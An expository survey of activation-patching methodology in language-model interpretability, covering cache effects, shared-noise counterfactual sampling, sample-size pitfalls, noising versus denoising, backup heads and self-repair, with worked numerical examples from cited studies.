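In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) describe a case with no text effect to remove. They asked Qwen3-4B for a whole number from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. When they increased the activation of one MLP neuron at the last position before the answer, the model answered 15. It wrote "1" first in both runs, and the edit had ended by the time it processed that digit. Because the text before the second digit was identical, only a difference in the cache could have changed that digit.

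After the "1", the margin (the log-probability of "7" minus that of "5") was 0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it. The two runs differed only in their cache entries for layers 30 to 35 at a single position, so exchanging all of those entries necessarily made each run reproduce the other exactly. Exchanging only layers 32 and 33 is more informative, and it moved each run's margin about 68 per cent of the way to the other's.

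Only one of those two equal movements changed the answer. Putting the edited entries into the unedited run lowered the margin from 0.390 to 0.104, and the answer stayed at 17. Putting the normal entries into the edited run raised the margin from −0.030 to 0.257, and the answer returned to 17. An experimenter who counted only changed answers would conclude that restoring 17 is easier than producing 15, although the only difference is how far each run started from the point where the answer changes.

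Visible changes like this one are rare. Of the 199 edits Huang and Liu measured, only one changed the most probable number. In that prompt, the gap between the log-probabilities of 17 and 15 was 0.39, while the median gap over 18 prompts was 19.8. On another prompt, a similar edit reduced the gap from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed at 17. Identical outputs are therefore poor evidence that a patch had no cache effect.

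Filler text is another way to keep the words the same. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a model adds a remembered fact to a given number, with up to 100 dots before the answer. The donor and recipient runs share the number but need different facts. Copying only the donor's cache entries at the dots into the recipient run moved the donor's answer from 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. The dots are the same in both runs, so the information about the donor's fact must have come from the hidden states.

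### Two caches for the same conversation

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, come closest to the full two-by-two design, though with steering instead of patching. They told a model that it was in one of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7", and asked for a few sentences about the experience. The model described each zone six times. During the turns about one of the zones, they added a vector that distinguishes passages about pleasant states from passages about unpleasant ones. They then turned off the steering and asked the model to choose a zone. The score was the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name.

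Steering changed the descriptions, so the choice could depend on the text alone. Berg and Kaiser therefore compared the original cache with one that the model rebuilt from the same text without steering. In a separate experiment, they had the model write all the descriptions without steering and added the steering vector only while it rebuilt the cache. Together, the two experiments cover all four combinations of steered or unsteered text with a steered or unsteered cache.

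In OLMo-2-32B, both the text and the cached hidden states affected the model's preference. Positive steering made the descriptions more positive, and those words made the model favour the zone they described even with an unsteered cache. Keeping the original, steered cache strengthened the preference further. In one session with text written without steering, the score was 1.78 with an ordinary cache and 3.53 with a steered one. The 1.78 reflects what the model happened to write about the two zones, so caches are compared within a session. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Five of the seven models showed a robust cache effect.

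The cache effect was similar on steered and unsteered text, with a detectable difference in three models, of 11 to 16 per cent. Conflict between the text and the cache therefore can't explain most of the effect. The text and the cache could also have opposing effects. When the cache came from steering in the opposite direction to the text, the model could reject the zone it had described more favourably.

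These results don't necessarily contradict Vitenko's, in which altered cache entries hardly changed the later text. Vitenko steered about one token in a hundred, while Berg and Kaiser steered every token in half of the turns. Berg and Kaiser also measured a choice between two labels with little else to favor either one, so a small effect could be detected.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) uses the same combination of ordinary text and altered cache to test whether models can detect an intervention. The experimenters add a concept vector in the middle layers while Qwen-32B processes a first exchange with fixed wording. They remove the vector before asking the model whether anything was injected, so the model can't infer the answer from odd wording in its own reply.

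Rebuilding a cache can introduce a small error because, as *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) notes, processing a text in one pass gives slightly different numbers from processing it with a cache. The experimenter should therefore also rebuild the unpatched run's cache without any patch and measure how much the score changes. This change shows how much of an apparent cache effect could be due to rounding.

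### Scoring a fixed response under two prompts

For long answers, the experimenter can keep one complete response fixed and measure how a patch changes the prediction at every token. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* to find out how a user's opinion influences a model's reasoning. The model reads a story about a moral conflict and judges whether its author is in the wrong. One version of the prompt adds "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

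The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A keyword search followed by manual inspection found explicit mentions of the suggestion in 4 of 500 responses from Gemma and 113 of 500 from DeepSeek.

Im and colleagues generated a response to each version and scored both responses under both prompts. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the two predictions. Because the earlier words are the same under both prompts, this difference comes from the prompt and the hidden states computed from it. A patch then copies states from one prompt's run into the other's, and its score is

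recovery = 1 − (divergence with the patch / divergence without it)

If the average divergence falls from 0.100 to 0.084, for example, recovery is 16 per cent.

To decide where to patch, they trained a small network to edit the residual stream so that the predictions under one prompt would match those under the other. The most influential edits were largely at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, and at the words of the final question. They then patched the original model's own states at these positions. Because the prompts differ in length, they matched tokens by their position in the response.

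Patching only the filler tokens recovered 11.4 per cent of the divergence in Gemma, and patching only the question recovered 11.3 per cent in DeepSeek. Patching both recovered 16.2 per cent in Gemma and 19.3 per cent in DeepSeek. Recovery was 2.3 to 8.1 times as high as from patching the same number of random tokens. This is good evidence that these positions matter more than typical ones, though patching both still leaves over 80 per cent of the divergence.

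Some of the recovery may also come from predictions made at the patched positions themselves. The model predicts the first word of the next line from the state at the line break, so patching that state can correct this prediction without affecting anything later. Patching random tokens can also correct the predictions made there, but predictions under the two prompts may differ more than usual at the start of a line. Leaving the patched positions out of the score would show how much of the effect reaches other tokens.

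Keeping the response fixed removes any effect the patch would have by changing the text the model writes, which may be the part that matters most to a user. After one patch, Gemma became more likely to say that it would "determine" whether the author was in the wrong, where the original had "choose". With a fixed response, this counts as a shift at one token, but in free generation the new word could change the rest of the argument. The recovery figures therefore don't show how much of DeepSeek's ten-point loss of accuracy passes through the patched tokens. Averaging over all four combinations of prompt and response also hides any interaction between the two, which the same data could reveal if the results were reported separately.

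### Why one pair of outputs proves little

Measuring the full effect of a patch requires free generation, where chance also changes the text. Suppose two unpatched runs of the same prompt choose the same token with probability 0.98 at each step, as long as they have agreed so far. This is roughly what happens if the most probable token always has a probability of 99 per cent. The chance that they agree through 200 tokens is

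0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 per cent. Half of all such pairs differ by the 35th token. If a patched and an unpatched answer differ, then, the patch need not have done anything.

The simplest solution is to sample many patched and unpatched answers and compare how often each kind has the property of interest. If "1889" appears in 40 of 100 patched answers and 5 of 100 unpatched ones, the patch clearly has an effect. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness but produces only one answer per prompt. The result can then depend on whether there is a near tie between tokens somewhere in that answer, as in the choice between 17 and 15.

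### Giving both runs the same random draws

Another option is to make the runs share their luck. The Gumbel-max trick makes this possible by separating the random part of sampling from the model's computation. The software draws a random number g for every token w in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit, and chooses the highest total:

next token = the w with the largest value of logit(w) + g(w)

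Each g is a sample from the Gumbel distribution, computed as −ln(−ln u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. Tokens chosen this way have exactly the usual softmax probabilities, but because the noise is now a separate list of numbers, the experimenter can store it and reuse it in the patched run.

Suppose the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" are 2 and 0, which gives "Rome" a probability of 88 per cent. A patch raises the logit of "Paris" to 1.6, and the probability of "Rome" falls to 60 per cent. Two possible noise draws give these totals:

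| Noise for "Rome" and "Paris" | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 3.0 and 0.2, so "Rome" | 3.0 and 1.8, so "Rome" |
| 0.3 and 1.1 | 2.3 and 1.1, so "Rome" | 2.3 and 2.7, so "Paris" |

With shared noise, the two runs choose different words 28 per cent of the time, which equals the change in probability. With separate noise, they would differ 42 per cent of the time, and even two unpatched runs would differ 21 per cent.

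*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the Gumbel method because it is counterfactually stable, meaning that a different token can replace the original only if its odds relative to the original have risen. Fixing the software's random seed doesn't always guarantee this. Some programs lay the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and choose the token whose interval contains a single random number. Suppose "Rome", "Paris" and "Milan" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random number is 0.75, which selects "Paris". A patch then lowers "Rome" to 0.3 and raises the others in proportion, to 0.42 and 0.28. The number 0.75 now selects "Milan". The Gumbel method would keep "Paris", because the patch did not raise the odds of either other token relative to it.

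The two sampling methods give the same probabilities as each other, both with the patch and without it, so ordinary sampling can't show which one pairs patched and unpatched texts correctly. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the more general point that a claim about what a particular text would have been under an intervention depends on an assumption about how randomness enters the sampling. They chose Gumbel noise partly because it has long been used in models of human choice.

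### Recovering the noise behind an existing text

If nobody stored the noise, the experimenter can still draw noise that would have produced the text. Ravfogel and colleagues do this at each position as follows:

1. Run the original model on the text so far to get the logits.
2. Draw the winning total for the token that actually appears. It follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits.
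3. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, accepting only values below the winning total.
4. Subtract each logit from its total. The remainder is the noise.

With this noise, the original model reproduces the text exactly, and the altered model produces a counterfactual version. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so one text can have several counterfactuals, and the experimenter should draw more than one.

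Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of altering a model. They gave GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and sampled up to 25 further tokens. They then generated counterfactuals from altered versions of the models. One alteration used MEMIT, which edits facts in a model's weights, to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. Another changed the home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Few Wikipedia sentences concern either subject, so a precise edit should leave nearly all of them unchanged.

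The MEMIT edits had the smallest side effects of the methods tested, but the edit distance between the original and counterfactual texts was still 10 to 15 per cent. Steering and instruction tuning changed the text more. In one example, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player after instruction tuning. Random sampling can't explain these differences, because both texts used the same sampling noise and would have been identical without an intervention.

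They also tested 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6 per cent of the counterfactuals and still in Paris in the rest. Other details also changed. For example, a museum established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The edit may have changed the founder directly, or the model may have produced a pope because it had just written "Rome". Forcing the unedited model to write "Rome", with the same noise, would separate the two explanations.

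Shared noise can't separate these effects by itself, because the intervention can still act through both the hidden states and the text. It ensures that the first difference between the texts comes from the intervention. After that, the two runs have different text in context, and small differences in token choice accumulate rapidly, as Ravfogel and colleagues observe.

The noise also becomes less useful after that point. Each number belongs to a position and a token, so a high value for "in" at the fifth position favours "in" there regardless of the words before it. If the patched text has one extra word, the noise that led to "1889" in the original applies one word too early. Each text is still a valid sample, but the later parts may vary almost as much as those of unrelated samples. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, adds an adjustable weight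 to control how strongly the replayed noise preserves the original. Preserving the original more strongly can keep the texts similar for longer, but the tokens then no longer follow the altered model's probabilities.

The most useful result of shared noise for a patching study is therefore the step at which the texts first differ. The average of this step over many noise draws measures how soon the patch changes the text, without counting the later effects of that change.

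### Twenty-four trials per layer

Akarlar's study of false answers illustrates how chance and the text route can affect conclusions about a patch. It argues that a model commits to a false answer early and that such an answer is hard to undo. Each patch copies one state at layer l and step t, h_recipient(l, t) ← h_donor(l, t). The study has four patching conditions and an unpatched baseline. Each layer gets 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. The intervals in the table are 95 per cent Wilson intervals, which suit proportions from small samples:

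| Condition | Outcome counted | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state into a false run, best layer | Correct | 33.3% (8 of 24) | 18.0–53.3% |
| False state into a correct run, best layer | False | 87.5% (21 of 24) | 69.0–95.7% |
| Correct state from another prompt into a false run | Correct | 12.5% (6 of 48) | 5.9–24.7% |
| State from another false run of the same prompt | Correct | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 4.3–31.0% |
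| No patch, new sample | Correct | 10.4% (5 of 48) | 4.5–22.2% |

Akarlar concludes that corrupting a correct answer is much easier than correcting a false one. The reported correction rate comes from the best of 28 layers, but the p-value of 0.025 for its difference from the baseline doesn't account for that selection. The average correction rate over all layers was 16.0 per cent. If that were the true rate at every layer, the best of 28 would still have at least 8 successes in 24 about 55 per cent of the time.

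The results also vary no more from layer to layer than chance predicts, so they give no reason to single out any layer. With 24 trials and a true rate of 16.0 per cent, the standard deviation should be about 7.5 percentage points, and the observed value was 6.5. For corruption, the expected value is 9.5 and the observed value was 9.1.

Three parts of the study include the same patch, at layer 20 and step 1, but report different results for it. Its correction rate was 20.8 per cent in the comparison of layers, 29.2 per cent in the comparison of steps, and 12.5 per cent in the test of longer patches. Its corruption rate was 87.5 per cent in the comparison of layers, the highest of any layer, but only 58.3 per cent in the test of longer patches. The claim that correction requires a sustained intervention is based on that last test, in which patching four steps instead of one at layer 20 raised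 the correction rate from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent. If the one-step rate were the 29.2 per cent found in the comparison of steps, the rise would be only 4.1 percentage points.

The corruption rate should be compared with how often an unpatched run turns out false, but Akarlar compares it with the 10.4 per cent of resampled runs that were correct. In the first round of sampling, 55 per cent of runs on the 27 prompts with mixed results were false and 32 per cent were correct. The average corruption rate over the layers was 68.5 per cent, which is not far above 55. Some of the apparent asymmetry may arise because these prompts tend to produce false answers even without patching.

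Even the 10.4 per cent looks low, since the eight prompts with the fewest correct completions averaged 16 per cent in the first round. A better baseline for either direction would keep the words the recipient had written before the patch and resample only what follows, so that patched and unpatched runs start from the same text.

The patch may also still act through the text, because patching at step 1 brings in the state of the donor's first word. When the prompt asks for the capital of Myanmar, correct runs begin with "Naypyidaw" and false ones with "Yangon". Patching the lowest layer, which comes close to swapping the first word, corrected 25.0 per cent of the false runs and corrupted 66.7 per cent of the correct ones. These rates are at least close to the average for all layers. Replacing the first word in an unpatched run would show whether the patch does anything more than change that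 word.

Akarlar acknowledges the wide intervals and the uncorrected search over layers, and recommends running at least 100 trials per condition and choosing the layers in advance. With 100 trials, a rate of one third would have an interval of about 25 to 43 per cent.

### Variation between prompts

The effect of a patch also varies between prompts, so taking more samples from the same few prompts would solve only part of the problem. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for one-token answers, which involve no sampling. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of patching each connection on each prompt. The standard deviation over prompts was often about half the mean, and with attribution patching it often exceeded the mean.

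Getting an average with a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean takes 25 prompts if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 100 if it equals the mean.

The variation also affects which connections a circuit includes. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their connections. The overlap was 0.790 with new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

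The choice of method could matter even more. For the task about years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one change of settings produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap from at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They did not test open-ended generation, where sampling adds to the variation between prompts.

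With P prompts and k sampled answers per prompt, the standard error of an average effect is

√(B/P + W/(P·k))

where B is the variance between prompts and W the variance between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the success rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and single answers within a prompt vary with one of about 45, so that B is 0.04 and W is 0.20:

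| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 11.5 points |
| 8 | 30 | 240 | 7.6 points |
| 80 | 3 | 240 | 3.7 points |

With eight prompts, even unlimited sampling would leave an error of 7.1 points. For the same reason, an experimenter who resamples the data to estimate uncertainty should keep all answers to the same prompt together. Im and colleagues do this by resampling the source prompts. Treating each answer, or each token of a fixed response, as an independent observation would make the uncertainty interval too narrow.

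## Backup components within one forward pass

Suppose that a model can reach the right answer through either of two attention heads, A and B, and that each is enough by itself. The score is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. If the experimenter noises only one head in the clean run, the other still produces the answer and the score stays at 1. Noising both lowers the score to 0. An experimenter who noises one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Denoising would suggest that both matter, because restoring either head alone in the corrupted run raises the score from 0 to 1.

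Now suppose that the model needs both heads, for instance because A finds a name and B copies it to the output. Noising either head lowers the score from 1 to 0. Denoising one of them has no effect, since the other is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two arrangements as OR and AND:

| Patch | Effect if either head is enough (OR) | Effect if the model needs both (AND) |
|---|---|---|
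| Noise one head | 0 | 1 |
| Noise both heads | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise one head | 1 | 0 |
| Denoise both heads | 1 | 1 |

All of this can happen within a single forward pass, before the model has written anything.

### The interaction inside a patching score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define the difference between noising and denoising exactly. Let Y be the score and M the component that the experimenter patches:

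NIE = Y(clean) − Y(clean run with M corrupted)

PIE = Y(corrupted run with M clean) − Y(corrupted)

INT = NIE − PIE

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and INT is the interaction effect. In the OR case, the clean run and both patched runs score 1 and the corrupted run scores 0, so PIE is 1, NIE is 0 and INT is −1. In the AND case, only the clean run scores 1, so PIE is 0, NIE is 1 and INT is 1. A negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the model is in its normal state.

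Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the natural indirect effect, defined it as the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE. Their naming follows a later convention from epidemiology.

Interactions arise because a component's output joins a residual stream that also carries everything else. If the later layers only added up their inputs, a component would have the same effect whatever the rest of the stream contained. Attention weights, MLPs and normalization are not additive, however. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

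INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, δ_B is the same difference for the rest of the stream, and H is the average second derivative of the score, which measures how curved the later computation is. In an invented example, a later layer multiplies one number from M by one number from the rest of the stream. Both are 0 in the corrupted run, and in the clean run they are 2 and 3. The clean score is then 6, the other three runs score 0, and INT is 6. If the prompts were half as far apart, the numbers would be 1 and 1.5 and the interaction only 1.5.

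Noising and denoising should therefore agree when the two prompts are close. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings:

| Task and model | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | The two names change places | 0.919 |
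| Years, GPT-2 small | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names, none repeated | 0.509 |
| Names, GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names, none repeated | 0.15 |
| Years, GPT-2 XL | The first year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

At a correlation of 0.10, a head's rank under noising barely predicts its rank under denoising. Artificial benchmarks can hide this problem. Researchers sometimes test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from a program, because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, no component had an interaction above 0.00001.

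### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known case of redundancy comes from the names task with John and Mary. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. Besides the three name movers, the circuit includes two negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the model still mostly preferred the right name. They then looked for other heads with a direct effect of more than 2 per cent on the logit difference, and labelled eight of them backup name movers. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the answer's logit, without counting how later layers respond.

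Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated this ablation and measured who made up for the loss:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Direct effect of the 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Direct effect of the other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers had contributed 2.52, but the model lost only 0.28 when they were removed. The backup heads gained 1.11, and the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, gained 1.17. So at least half of the compensation came from heads not labeled "backup".

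In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at the last token by replacing it with values from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect before and after the ablation.

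"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) found that for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less total damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause. The researchers had expected at least that much damage, because ablation may also break later layers that rely on the ablated one. Instead, some later layers compensated. Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the most probable answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

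These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear function of the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the response, and nearly all of that response came from MLPs. Kevin Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. This Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

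McGrath and colleagues also note that a small ablation effect can have two different explanations. A later component may replace what the experimenter removed, or a later component may always cancel the ablated component's output, so removing that output doesn't change the answer.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They ablated heads in several families of models, in many cases over a million tokens, and defined

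self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be near zero at one token and exceed the head's direct effect at another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction.

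Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from components that react to the ablation. Before the final logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream a little smaller, so LayerNorm scales up whatever is left. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If the remaining 14.5 grows by 2 per cent, the new logit is 14.79, and the loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda found that this effect made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average over many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scaling went up on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head mattered most when they replaced its output with values from other text, and on all of those tokens when they replaced it with zeros. An experimenter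 can remove this source of repair by keeping the normalization factor from the unpatched run.

Much of the rest came from a few neurons that had been partly cancelling the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons differed from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

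They also saw the backup name movers copying names in ordinary text. These heads are therefore not spares that only wait for a failure.

Partial repair is often harmless when finding circuits, because a few components usually have far larger effects than the others. A head that loses half its measured effect may still stand out. But the search can miss a borderline head, and on a narrow task the repair can be almost complete.

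### What noising and denoising each miss

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much this matters for the names task, using 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero:

| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
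| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but it ranks twelfth under noising. L9H6 falls from second place to 142nd because corrupting this name mover raises the logit difference by 0.47. An experimenter who used only noising and kept the top ten heads would miss two of the three name movers.

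Denoising misses most of a different group, nine heads in the early and middle layers that work together to detect which name occurs twice. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising, at 19th. This is the AND pattern, since restoring one of these heads does little while the others still process a prompt without a repeated name. Running both tests takes twice as much compute but avoids both errors.

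INT shows that a head interacts with something but not with what. To find that out, the experimenter has to patch two heads or groups together:

cross-interaction of A and B = effect of noising both − effect of noising A − effect of noising B

In the OR case this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and in the AND case it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. These signs are the opposite of those for INT, so they are easy to mix up. A positive cross-interaction means that each part matters more when the other is removed.

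A true backup should therefore have a positive cross-interaction with the name movers. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that only four of the eight heads labelled backups behave much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested these four and found that three, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, had practically the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02. This is expected for L9H0 because all three name movers are in the same layer or the next, so their output never reaches it. These three heads contribute to the answer in parallel with the name movers rather than replacing them.

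The heads that did change were less like name movers. L10H2, which attends equally to both names, went from an effect of 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 went from −0.36 to 0.24, so it hurt the intact model but helped the damaged one. The changes across all eight heads total about 1.06, of which L11H2 accounts for 0.60. The negative name mover L10H7 changed even more, from −1.25 to 0.27.

Interactions also complicate the usual test of a finished circuit. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The gap comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. These heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit was ablated, however, ablating them too raised the logit difference by 1.08, so they had been shifting the output towards the wrong name. Whether the 118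 heads are useful therefore depends on whether the other 26 are ablated, which no single score for them can show.

The task about years is another example. Ablating one early MLP layer of GPT-2 small lowers performance by 0.374, and ablating only the next layer lowers it by 0.517, which sum to 0.891. Ablating both together lowers it by 1.107, because their functions overlap.

### Conditional co-ablation

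Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes about 10,000 patches, and larger groups quickly become impossible. Gong and colleagues avoid the search by starting from a set of heads that the experimenter already considers important. Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for heads whose effect grows once this primary set is gone:

1. Run the intact model, then ablate each candidate head by itself and record how the logits change.
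2. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
3. Ablate the primary set together with each candidate, and compare the logits with those from step 2.
4. Rank the candidates by the size of their effect in step 3 minus its size in step 1.

In the OR example with head A as the primary set, head B has an effect of 0 in step 1 and 1 in step 3, so its score is 1. An irrelevant head scores 0, as does a head that matters equally in both conditions, so the score distinguishes backups from heads that are simply important.

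The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model:

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit and v̄ is the weighted average change. Raising every logit by the same amount gives a size of zero, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. With three primary heads and 141 candidates, the method takes 284 runs over the prompts.

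The method ranked the documented backup higher in 94.1 per cent of all pairings of one of the eight backups with a non-backup head, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The best standard attribution method, applied to the intact model, reached 66.5 per cent, and using step 3 without subtracting step 1 reached 75.8 per cent. Four of the eight backups were among the method's top eight heads. However, a simpler ranking that needs no ablation reached 93 per cent. It sorts the heads by how closely the size of their output in the intact model tracks that of the name movers.

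Two controls strengthen the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that roughly matched the name movers in damage and depth. With these as the primary set, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so causing similar damage isn't enough to reveal the backups. Freezing the normalization factors raised the figure to 98.3 per cent, so LayerNorm did not produce the result.

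The labels are a weaker point. Kevin Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by ablating the name movers and seeing which other heads then had an effect, so a similar procedure should find the same ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results also suggest that some of the eight aren't backups. Gong and colleagues partly address this with a second list of five heads, which they chose using attention patterns and other properties of the intact model. The method ranked those five correctly 98.3 per cent of the time.

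Joint ablation is the clearest evidence that the redundancy matters. Removing the three name movers lowers performance by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven individual effects, 0.67.

Outside this circuit the evidence is weaker. In twelve tests with four kinds of primary head, the rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven of them. In eight other models, the experimenters removed the main induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and then ten more heads. Removing the ten that the method chose always did more damage than removing ten random ones, but in three models removing the next-strongest induction heads did even more. The method also depends on the choice of primary set, and an experimenter whose first noising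 scan missed the name movers would not know to include them.

### Opposition that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some components, which it calls counterweights, always oppose an important signal. When an ablation removes the signal, the counterweights have less to oppose, and the drop in their opposition looks like repair. In this account, they do not start doing something new when another component fails, although the word "backup" suggests that they do.

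To test this, they vary the signal gradually instead of deleting it. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. On the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the neuron at 4, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint of 3, and a dose of −1 sets it to the false statement's value of 2. Every ablation corresponds to some dose. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −3, far beyond the false statement's value, so zero ablation does much more than remove the information.

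At each dose λ, Ahmad and colleagues measure how much a later component r contributes to the answer. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γλ

The slope γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a relay, which passes the signal on. For true statements, a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B has an own value of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73. It therefore lowers the logit margin of the right answer by 1.06 in the normal model and by 0.33 at dose 0, but raises it by 0.40 at dose −1. Comparing only the normal model with dose −1 would suggest that the neuron acts as a backup.

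In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested on whether a statement is true or false, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect. Of 81 later neurons and directions that these core neurons can influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The 81 were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for other components.

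They also applied the method to the names task, with the name movers L9H9 and L9H6 as the signal. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had a slope of −0.89, while the next largest was −0.13. The supposed backups L10H10 and L10H1 had slopes of −0.02 and −0.004, which agrees with Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that these heads hardly depend on the name movers.

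### Evidence for each reading

An experiment that only deletes the signal can't distinguish a dormant backup from a counterweight. In this invented example, each contributes 1 more after deletion than before:

| Strength of the main signal | Contribution of a dormant backup | Contribution of a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | −1 |
| Half | 0 | −0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 |

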